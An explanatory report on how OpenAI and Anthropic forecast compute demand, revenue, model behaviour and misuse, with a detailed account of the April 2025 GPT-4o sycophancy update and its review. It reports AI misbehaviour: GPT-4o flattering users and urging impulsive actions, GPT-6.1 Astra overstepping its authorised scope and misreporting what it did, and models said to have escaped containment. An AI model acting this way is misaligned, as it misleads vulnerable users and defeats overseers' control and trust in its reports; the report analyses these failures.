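Anthropic's contracts support the claim that surplus capacity is expensive. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports, from the prospectus the company filed in October before going public, that it had agreed to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing. It owes much of that however little its customers use, and many of them can cut their spending or leave with little or no notice. By November, the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, totaled $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Some of these arrangements are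 less firm than the total suggests. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion in arrangements that depend on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or that include a right to terminate.

But an AI developer can use chips that customers don't need for research. In a simplified model that Amodei described to Patel, a company spends half its computing power on serving customers and half on training new models. If demand is lower than expected, the spare chips go to research and the company makes a loss. If demand is higher, the company takes chips from research and profits rise. Amodei called this a "hellish demand prediction problem". The model implies that the company loses less than the full price of its surplus chips, since the research has some value.

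It also means that a shortage is partly a choice. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. It could probably have served more customers by slowing its research, although some of the research hardware may have been hard to reassign.

Being short of capacity was also expensive. In one quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which costs more than its long-term contracts, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It also rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with 220,000 graphics processors, from SpaceX. Some subscribers said they were cancelling because of poor performance. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that software bugs caused some of the poor performance, so not every lost customer resulted from the capacity plan.

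### The Astra subscription pause

OpenAI ran short of capacity in September 2026, after it launched GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate a computer much as a person does. According to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the company first gave access to only a handful of business customers to allow time to add capacity, then opened the model to paying users. On 10 September, about a week after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscribers and upgrades to its $200-a-month plan, though existing subscribers kept their access.

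The staged start shows that OpenAI expected demand to strain its systems. Thibault Sottiaux, its head of product, still called the demand "unprecedented" and wrote that he had "not seen anything like it", even after earlier periods of steep growth. This suggests that the company foresaw the strain but underestimated it. OpenAI has published no forecast, so the size of the error is unknown.

The pause is weak evidence of how many people wanted Astra. Sottiaux said OpenAI chose the $200 plan because it put the most strain on its systems, and OpenAI had warned that Astra could use up subscribers' allowances faster than its previous flagship model. A modest number of very active users could therefore have caused the shortage. Subscribers also pay a fixed price, so turning away a heavy user may cost OpenAI little profit. In the formula, Cu is low for such a customer, so a sensible plan would leave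 some of this demand unmet.

OpenAI had also paused subscriptions in November 2023, when it stopped selling the $20 ChatGPT Plus plan after its first developer conference led to a surge in use. Its available computing power then grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. Repeated underestimates of demand could explain two shortages almost three years apart with a large expansion in between, but the same pattern would be expected if OpenAI never buys enough computing power to cover its busiest weeks.

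### Revenue and user projections

Revenue projections allow a more direct comparison, because a company can miss them in either direction. The Information reported that Anthropic projected 2025 revenue of $2 billion in its base case and $4 billion in its optimistic case. Actual revenue was $4.585 billion, according to a prospectus summary that ChatGPT wrote for Hetzscholdt's *Anthropic S-1* (2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives a projection for the second quarter of 2026 that Anthropic shared with investors once it had the first quarter's results.

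Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT had missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets in 2026.

| What the company projected | Projection or target | Result | Result divided by projection | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue in 2025 | $2 billion base, $4 billion optimistic | $4.585 billion | 2.3 and 1.1 | The Information; Hetzscholdt |
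| Anthropic's run rate at the end of 2025 | $9 billion | About $9 billion | 1.0 | Reuters; VentureBeat |
| Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | $10.9 billion | $11.555 billion | 1.06 | Augment; Sacra |
| Anthropic's run rate in 2026 | $20 billion base, $26 billion best case | About $80 billion by the end of October | 4.0 and 3.1 | Reuters; Sacra |
| ChatGPT's weekly users at the end of 2025 | 1 billion | 900 million two months later | 0.9 | Bloomberg; OpenAI's later count |

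Anthropic's projections were accurate over a few months. Reuters reported the $9 billion goal in October, when the company was already on track to meet it, and the quarterly projection was off by 6 percent. Profit was harder to predict, even over a single quarter. Augment gives a projected operating profit of $559 million for the second quarter, compared with the $974 million in Hetzscholdt's summary.

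The errors were much larger over a full year, and Anthropic's revenue passed even the optimistic case in both 2025 and 2026. Anthropic may have underestimated its growth both times, or it may have given investors figures it was confident of beating, since a company suffers more for missing a projection than for exceeding one.

Extending the past trend would have predicted Anthropic's 2026 revenue better than the company's own forecasts did. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's had been growing 3.4-fold. Both companies expected slower growth in 2026, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Epoch AI called its extrapolation aggressive and noted that Anthropic's growth had slowed to a sevenfold annual pace since July 2025. Sevenfold growth from $9 billion would bring Anthropic to $63 billion by the end of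 2026, which is already too low but far closer than the company's own best case. The same method probably overestimated OpenAI's revenue, since OpenAI expected to grow more slowly than its trend and still missed sales targets.

The two companies' errors are also connected, because forecasting one developer's sales partly means forecasting its rivals' products. OpenAI missed its sales targets after Anthropic had gained ground in programming and business software, so some of the revenue Anthropic did not expect may be revenue OpenAI had counted on.

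OpenAI dismissed the Journal's report as "prime clickbait" and said the company was "firing on all cylinders", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI called the growth report clickbait*. Neither phrase contradicts the user figure. But one billion is a round number, so it looks more like an ambition than an estimate.

The targets still mattered because OpenAI had signed contracts for computing power that depended on growth. Quartz (2026), citing the Journal, reported that chief financial officer Sarah Friar told colleagues the company might be unable to pay for future contracts if revenue did not grow faster. Board members also questioned the data centre deals. Amodei had described this danger two months earlier, although OpenAI was short of capacity again by September.

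In 2025 OpenAI made one of its boldest projections, revenue of $100 billion in 2028, which can't yet be checked against results. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company whose revenue had grown from about $10 billion to $100 billion so quickly. A year later, that lack of precedent is weaker evidence against the projection, because Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion to about $80 billion in ten months, though Anthropic has yet to earn that much in a full year. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At, a harsh critic of both companies' finances, called their earlier projections "fairly accurate" and their newer ones "egregious and ridiculous".

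### Launches that faded

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, in September 2025. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes it as an attempt to win some of the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that goes to TikTok, YouTube and Instagram. OpenAI had hoped for another mass-market hit like ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. This ambition cannot be scored as a forecast because it had no number or date.

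Sora nevertheless fell far short of mass-market success. The app went viral while still invite-only, but downloads then fell from a peak of about 3.3 million to 1.1 million within a few months, according to TechBriefly (2026). The Decoder, also citing the Journal, reports that the app grew to about a million users, dropped to about 500,000 and never recovered, while costing OpenAI around $1 million a day. If that cost did not fall with usage, OpenAI was spending about $2 a day, or $60 a month, on each remaining user.

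Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported on 24 March 2026 that OpenAI would shut Sora down to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power. The company set closing dates of 26 April for the app and 24 September for the service that let developers use the model. A spokesperson told Engadget (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*) that the research team would work on simulating the world for robotics. The Decoder adds that OpenAI had run into copyright problems and that some staff worried about damage to the brand.

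Weak demand was therefore only part of the reason. The chips that ran Sora had become more valuable elsewhere, as OpenAI competed with Anthropic for programmers and businesses. OpenAI might have kept an app with half a million users if it had had plenty of spare capacity.

OpenAI's leaders wrongly expected interest in ChatGPT to fade within weeks, but the same prediction would have been right for Sora. A team would have had trouble telling from the first week's figures alone which product would hold people's interest.

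Two earlier additions to ChatGPT are harder to assess. OpenAI introduced plugins, which connected the chatbot to other companies' services, in March 2023 and withdrew them about a year later. By then it had launched customisable chatbots called GPTs, and in January 2024 it opened the GPT Store to distribute them. Replacing plugins so soon suggests they disappointed the company, but the shortfall cannot be measured without a target for their use. Opening the store also does not show whether GPTs met expectations.

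Overestimating demand can also leave a company with too many chips. Musk's company xAI built Colossus 1, the data centre that its competitor Anthropic later rented. VentureBeat reports that users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, never filled its capacity. If xAI built much of it to train models, the surplus is weaker evidence of how many users it expected. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that an analyst told Fortune the lease could bring in $3 billion to $4 billion a year. Overbuilding costs less while other developers are short of chips and will rent the surplus, but a company cannot count on that if demand falls across the industry.

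## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the model's withdrawal

When an AI company misjudges how a model will behave, the error affects the people who use it, and outsiders seldom learn what the company expected beforehand. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an exception, because OpenAI published a post-mortem on 2 May describing each stage of its review. Later that year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) added details that the company had left out in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, which drew on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

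GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first statement. OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch. It later wrote that it had not proactively announced the April one because it expected "a fairly subtle update". This explanation also served as an excuse, but it fits the company's conduct, since the release notes contained little about what had changed. Altman did post about the update on the day of its release, but said only that it improved the model's intelligence and personality.

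### The change in training

OpenAI refines its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave.

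The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, which carries information between conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering answer at 0.6, while user approval scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If training adds approval with weight w, the honest answer scores 0.8 + 0.5w in total and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w, so the honest answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.5. Two changes that each raise w from zero to 0.3 would both pass if tested separately.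 Together they raise it to 0.6, and the flattering answer scores higher.

Training on user ratings is risky for another reason. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025), an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, quotes John Schulman as suspecting that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Thumbs-up ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt. Someone who asks about their own poor business plan has a stake in hearing that it is brilliant, which a stranger reading the plan would not have.

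### What each stage of the review found

| Stage | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users preferred it and returned more often |
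| Expert testing | Staff talking to the model and judging its manner | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

None of the offline evaluations OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although the problem was already known. The Model Spec discouraged the behaviour, OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

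The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with people trying to misuse the model, but a sycophantic model endangers people who mean no harm and believe what it tells them. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, not to block releases. It reserved red teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail, for the most advanced models and risky new product features, so an update to an existing model's personality would not ordinarily have qualified.

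Engineers had made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. The A/B tests then compared these on a small number of users. Staff came to call the winning version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, a rate that had become an important measure at the company.

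The two accounts differ on what the testers said. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers worried more about a change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told The New York Times that the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

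Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack never entered the formal test reports. If the testers reported only a vague unease, OpenAI failed to foresee the effect, but if they identified the problem, the mistake was the managers' decision to launch anyway. The employees' version has some support in the post-mortem, where OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

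### Why OpenAI overruled its testers

OpenAI launched HH because the users who tried it liked it. Lambert finds this unsurprising, since AI researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores and learn to distrust gut feeling. He estimates that the company had hundreds of signals, nearly all of them good. Slightly odd models are also common, and testers can imagine faults that aren't there.

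The company could therefore be right to ignore a tester's objection, depending on how often such objections prove correct. Suppose that one update in ten is bad, and that testers object to 80 percent of the bad ones and 30 percent of the good ones. In 100 updates they would object to 8 bad ones and 27 good ones, so an update they objected to would have a 23 percent chance of being bad. Launching it would still make sense unless the harm from a bad update was more than about 3.4 times the benefit of a good one. With hundreds of millions of users, the harm could easily be that large. The company could also have delayed the update for a few weeks to investigate, which would have given up much less of the potential benefit than abandoning it.

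OpenAI mistakenly treated the A/B results as evidence against the testers' objection. Users may also approve of flattery, so a good result was about as likely for a sycophantic model as for an honest one, and it should barely have changed anyone's estimate of which kind HH was. Only a different measurement, such as asking independent readers to judge the answers, could have changed that estimate much. Willison called the decision to trust the A/B results over the testers the biggest miss of the affair.

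Some of the information that OpenAI needed existed before the launch, and some did not:

- Staff had the testers' objections, the Model Spec's guidance and years of research on sycophancy. In March, Altman and other leaders had also received a wave of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman had asked colleagues to look into it.
- Staff had seen emotional dependence on a product built with their technology. In 2020 they had debated whether to keep supplying Replika, an app for making chatbot friends. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research, later said that some of the harm from chatbots designed to keep people coming back was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".
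- Nobody had a measured rate of sycophancy for HH, or knew how its effect on a person would develop over weeks. OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress.

### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started at once. In one widely mocked example, a user proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI monitored early usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it wanted. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

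A favourable reading is that the episode shows correction working, as supporters of learning by releasing expect. OpenAI recognised the fault within two days of the full rollout, limited it the same night, removed it by Tuesday, and then explained its error in unusual detail. Lambert thinks the company handled the response very well, and he is impressed that such failures aren't more frequent given how little developers can measure. He also rejects the suspicion, which he says some respected colleagues held, that OpenAI made the model flattering on purpose.

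On a critical reading, OpenAI had a warning it could easily have heeded. By OpenAI's own account, while the update was live the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some of the people affected may have been in no state to notice.

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI returned hundreds of millions of people to a version from late March, known internally as GG. That version was also too flattering, though less so. Altman had acknowledged the earlier problem in a post that blamed "the last couple of" updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because it did not want to lose its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

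The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Few of these cases can be attributed to HH, which was in use for only five days. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who killed himself in April, had begun talking to the chatbot about suicide in March. OpenAI would probably have prevented little of this harm by blocking HH, but it might have prevented more if it had taken the testers' complaint as a reason to examine GG as well. The rollback is good evidence that OpenAI could quickly correct a fault that users found ridiculous and posted about, but the more dangerous conversations were private, and the people in them often liked the answers.

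### The removal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users had previously picked a model from a list that Altman called a "very confusing mess", according to Fortune (2025). GPT-5 instead used a router to choose automatically between faster and more thorough variants. GPT-5 was also less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking, so the withdrawal removed some of the behaviour that OpenAI had been trying to reduce.

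Users protested on Reddit and X. One wrote of having "lost my only friend overnight" (Fortune, 2025). Others, in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, complained of disrupted routines and wanted their former usage limits back, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Many people were also disappointed that GPT-5 was not a bigger advance. The size of the protest therefore overstates how many people were emotionally attached to the old model.

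Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o, but only for subscribers paying at least $20 a month. Altman wrote that the company had "for sure underestimated" how much some of the things people liked about GPT-4o mattered to them, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways (Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*). In another post, he said that suddenly withdrawing a model people depended on for their work was a mistake (quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*).

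Altman later gave a more precise account of the error. In remarks quoted by Futurism, he distinguished people who felt they had a relationship with ChatGPT, whom the company had been "aware of and thinking about", from hundreds of millions of others who had simply got used to a certain style of response. By this account, OpenAI had expected some users to be attached to the model but had overlooked how used to its style the others had become. That is plausible, but it is also the more comfortable explanation for a company that had just withdrawn a model it knew some people depended on.

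OpenAI had good reason to know that users can become attached to chatbots. Replika's users had been distraught when the app started charging for erotic messages, and some wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression. In 2024, some outside testers of ChatGPT's humanlike voice mode told it "I'll miss you" when they finished. The Replika case was the closer precedent because it showed how people react when a company restricts access to a chatbot they have grown fond of.

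OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that feedback about the model had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users choose warmer styles, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It correctly expected the loss to frustrate some of them. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model before its withdrawal. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

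The 0.1 percent figure understates how many people liked GPT-4o. Free users could not choose it, subscribers had to select it, and most daily counts would miss someone who used it once a week. Even so, ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and 0.1 percent of that would be 800,000 people.

### How common emotional use is

Conversation logs measure attachment better than protests do. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety team analysed a statistical sample of conversations and found, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that 0.15 percent of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively.

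The figures describe GPT-5's users, so the rates under GPT-4o may have been higher. They also don't show what caused the symptoms, since people with psychosis also use chatbots. A count of visible signs misses vulnerable people who have not yet said anything alarming. Mental health professionals told The New York Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because by some estimates 5 to 15 percent of the population is prone to delusional thinking.

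An earlier project by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined which users are affected. In autumn 2024, it surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The researchers had set out to study the effect of the humanlike voice and were surprised to find none. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, and their conversations had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Either way, a company that treats daily return visits as a sign of success is counting some visits from the people who are doing worst.

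An ordinary A/B test can barely detect shares this small. Suppose OpenAI gives the old model to 10,000 people and the new one to another 10,000, and the new model doubles the rate of possible psychosis or mania from 0.07 to 0.14 percent. We would expect 7 cases in the first group and 14 in the second. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The average rating would hardly move, because the other 9,986 people in the second group would outweigh the 14. With a million people in each group, the expected numbers would be 700 and 1,400, and the difference would be unmistakable to anyone who measured it.

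The same small shares can dominate a product's reception. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users when GPT-5 came out, so 0.15 percent of them was about a million people. If one in a hundred of those wrote a single angry post, there would be more than 10,000 posts, while the millions who didn't mind the change would have no reason to write. Journalists' reports of a revolt and a statement by OpenAI that nearly everyone had moved on could then both be true. To predict reception, a developer therefore has to estimate how strongly its most affected users feel, which an average of everyone's ratings does not show.

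### What OpenAI promised, and what it did later

In the post-mortem, OpenAI committed itself to several changes in how it reviews a launch:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and problems of personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only a proxy measure or testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
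- It would add tests for sycophancy, improve its other offline evaluations and A/B tests, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
- In some cases it would let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

GPT-5 was the first major test, and OpenAI did much better on sycophancy. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI found that GPT-5 did significantly better in simulated crises but was still weak in responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. OpenAI has since developed deployment simulation as a further test.

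The company did worse on communication. Three months after writing that there was no such thing as a small launch, it removed, without warning, a model that hundreds of millions of people were used to. It did give notice before the final retirement, which suggests that it learned to do so from the August protests rather than from its post-mortem on the April update.

OpenAI also faced commercial pressure that conflicted with the new rules. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year. This shows that the company still cared a great deal about the kind of measure that had favoured HH, though it does not prove that OpenAI weakened its launch review.

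#### GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a behavioural fault blocking a launch came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and in its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

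Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026). It fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on accurately telling users what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model sometimes went beyond what it had been asked to do without asking for directions.

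OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behavior, a category of risk that the company had promised in its post-mortem to take seriously. This was a change from April 2025, when it used its tests for deception mostly to track progress. OpenAI had also interrupted work over an earlier safety concern, about how people could misuse a model. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company paused some model development in August 2026 after finding that the first Astra model posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, moves alignment testing even earlier, to when the company's own staff start using a model.

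The GPT-6.1 Astra case does not test the harder half of the promise, which is to act on testers' objections even when the measurements are good. That conflict arose with HH, when only the testers objected. GPT-6.1 Astra's measurements were bad, so nobody had to choose the testers' judgment over them.

OpenAI also had stronger reasons to be careful in 2026. Since July, two of its models had escaped containment and breached the developer platform Hugging Face, and another had got into Australia's health database. The week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Under that much scrutiny, OpenAI might have held the model back even without its new rules. To tell whether the rules or the scrutiny mattered, one would need a case in which OpenAI blocked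 a popular, high-scoring model because its testers disliked it, at a time of less scrutiny.

Nobody can check whether the decision prevented any harm, either, because the public never used the model. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The press reports did not identify the two evaluations that the model did badly on, so outsiders cannot work out how far below the threshold it fell, or how close to the threshold OpenAI's released models had been.

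## Harms that were predicted and harms that were recorded

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in response to behaviour it had measured in its own tests. Misuse is harder to anticipate because it depends on what other people decide to do with a model once they have it. Developers write down some of the harms they expect, and journalists, regulators and developers later record some of the harms that occur.

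### What developers write about risk

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers describe with those that researchers describe and with the harms reported in the news. The developers' descriptions came from Hugging Face, a website where companies, universities and hobbyists publish AI models. Many models there have a model card, a page where the developer explains what the model does and where it falls short.

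In July 2024 the site held 461,181 model cards. A search for terms such as "bias", "misuse" and "limitations" found a section on risk in 64,116 of them, or 14 percent. In 54,448 of those sections the developer had written nothing of substance, usually leaving the site's template unchanged. The other 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of a risk, many copied from card to card. Removing duplicates left 2,863 distinct risks.

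The comparison uses the MIT Risk Repository, which collects 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, to represent researchers' views. For actual harms, it uses the AI Incident Database, whose volunteer editors gather news reports of events in which an AI system caused harm or failed. The database listed 869 incidents in January 2025. The table shows how the risks and incidents divide among seven categories.

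| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | About 40%, together with system failures | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | See above | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
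| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about faults they could find by testing a model, such as errors on long texts or on particular dialects. Those concerns were reasonable, since bias and system failures account for about half of the incidents. But malicious use makes up only 4% of the risks developers mention, compared with more than 20% of incidents. In one such incident, fraudsters used deepfake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The card for one text-to-video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which could cover that fraud but is too vague to help anyone prevent it.

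Compared with the incident record, researchers gave more attention to malicious use and much more to effects on jobs, inequality and the environment. Rao and colleagues don't regard this as a mistake. Such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace to one system, so they seldom appear in the news as incidents.

#### How far the comparison can be trusted

Anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, and most of the model cards there do not come from leading laboratories. Many describe small adaptations of other people's models. The companies behind closed models such as ChatGPT publish their risk assessments elsewhere, and OpenAI and Anthropic both employ people to study misuse. The 4 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of what those two companies expect.

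The incident database has a different bias, toward harms that make the news. It is more likely to include a faked video of a politician than a model that works slightly worse for speakers of one dialect. It also includes events that no one writing a model card could have been expected to predict, such as a warehouse robot rupturing a can of bear spray. Many incidents are older than the cards, so some developers could have read about a harm before listing it. The study compares what people pay attention to with what journalists report, so it only loosely tests forecasts against outcomes.

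A language model, GPT-4o, extracted the risks from the cards and sorted them. It agreed with human labels on 84 percent of a sample of 50 risks. Rao and colleagues also tried it on the MIT repository, which people had already sorted by hand, and it matched 83 percent of their labels. It put 32 of the 967 risks, about 3 percent, under malicious use when the human labels had them elsewhere, though Rao and colleagues argue that some of those choices were defensible. The researchers' 17 percent comes from human labels and the incidents' 22 percent from the model, so sorting differences may explain part of the five-point gap between them. The gap between 4 and 22 percent is far too large to be explained this way.

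Even if every mention were sorted correctly, these shares would not be probabilities. Suppose a card lists four kinds of bias and one kind of fraud, and the developer thinks each kind of bias has a 5 percent chance of causing harm within a year and the fraud has a 60 percent chance. Bias would get 80 percent of the mentions, although fraud is much more likely to cause harm by the developer's own estimate. The shares also have to add up to 100 percent, so a developer who adds ten lines about technical limitations lowers the share for misuse without becoming any less worried about it.

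The comparison still supports the modest conclusion that people who document models seldom write about what a dishonest user might do. Judging how well a leading company predicts misuse requires the company's own predictions and records of misuse, and OpenAI has published some of both.

### GPT-2 and the misuse OpenAI feared

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld all but the smallest version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses: fake news, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam or phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or money).

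The company acknowledged that there might be other uses it could not yet anticipate, and called its decision an experiment. It gave no probabilities or dates.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction to the warning among academics who study language. Some said the model was nothing special and OpenAI was seeking publicity. Researchers still disagreed six months later, when MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some considered the decision to withhold the full model a smart precaution and others a stunt.

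Over the following nine months OpenAI and its partners investigated whether people could misuse GPT-2 and whether anyone was doing so. They found that people clearly could. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real articles from The New York Times, although a person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles. A centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of the model to produce propaganda for white supremacists, jihadists, Marxists and anarchists.

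The Cornell researchers also measured how model size affected credibility. Readers rated the credibility of text from the largest version 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the medium one. OpenAI cited the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason to release the largest in November. The next largest was already public by then, so withholding the largest would have done very little to protect people.

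Solaiman and colleagues divided potential misusers of GPT-2 into amateurs, programmers able to build something like a spam tool, and highly skilled groups such as those backed by states. On public forums they found some talk of misusing the model, mostly from people who understood little about machine learning, and it had declined by mid-May. They attributed the talk to press coverage of the original announcement, so by warning about misuse, OpenAI may have drawn the attention of some of the people it was worried about. They found nobody writing code for such purposes and concluded that threats from the less skilled groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought", a rare written admission by a developer that it had overestimated a danger.

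How much such a finding should reassure anyone depends on how likely the monitoring was to catch each group. Suppose someone had put the chance that a particular group was misusing GPT-2 at 30 percent. If monitoring would catch amateurs 80 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to

0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 8 percent.

If it would catch a state-backed group only 10 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to

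0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) = 28 percent,

which is hardly a change. These numbers are invented, but Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the difference in kind. OpenAI had learned something about amateurs and almost nothing about governments.

### What OpenAI found on its GPT-3 service

OpenAI could observe misuse of GPT-3 directly because the model ran on the company's own systems. From June 2020, customers' software sent requests to it through an API, whereas anyone who downloaded GPT-2 could run it in private. OpenAI published what it had learned in March 2022.

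According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company focused particularly on influence operations, in which governments or other groups spread propaganda under false identities. It designed its customer rules and detection systems around the risks it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its programming model. It then caught and stopped hundreds of actors attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

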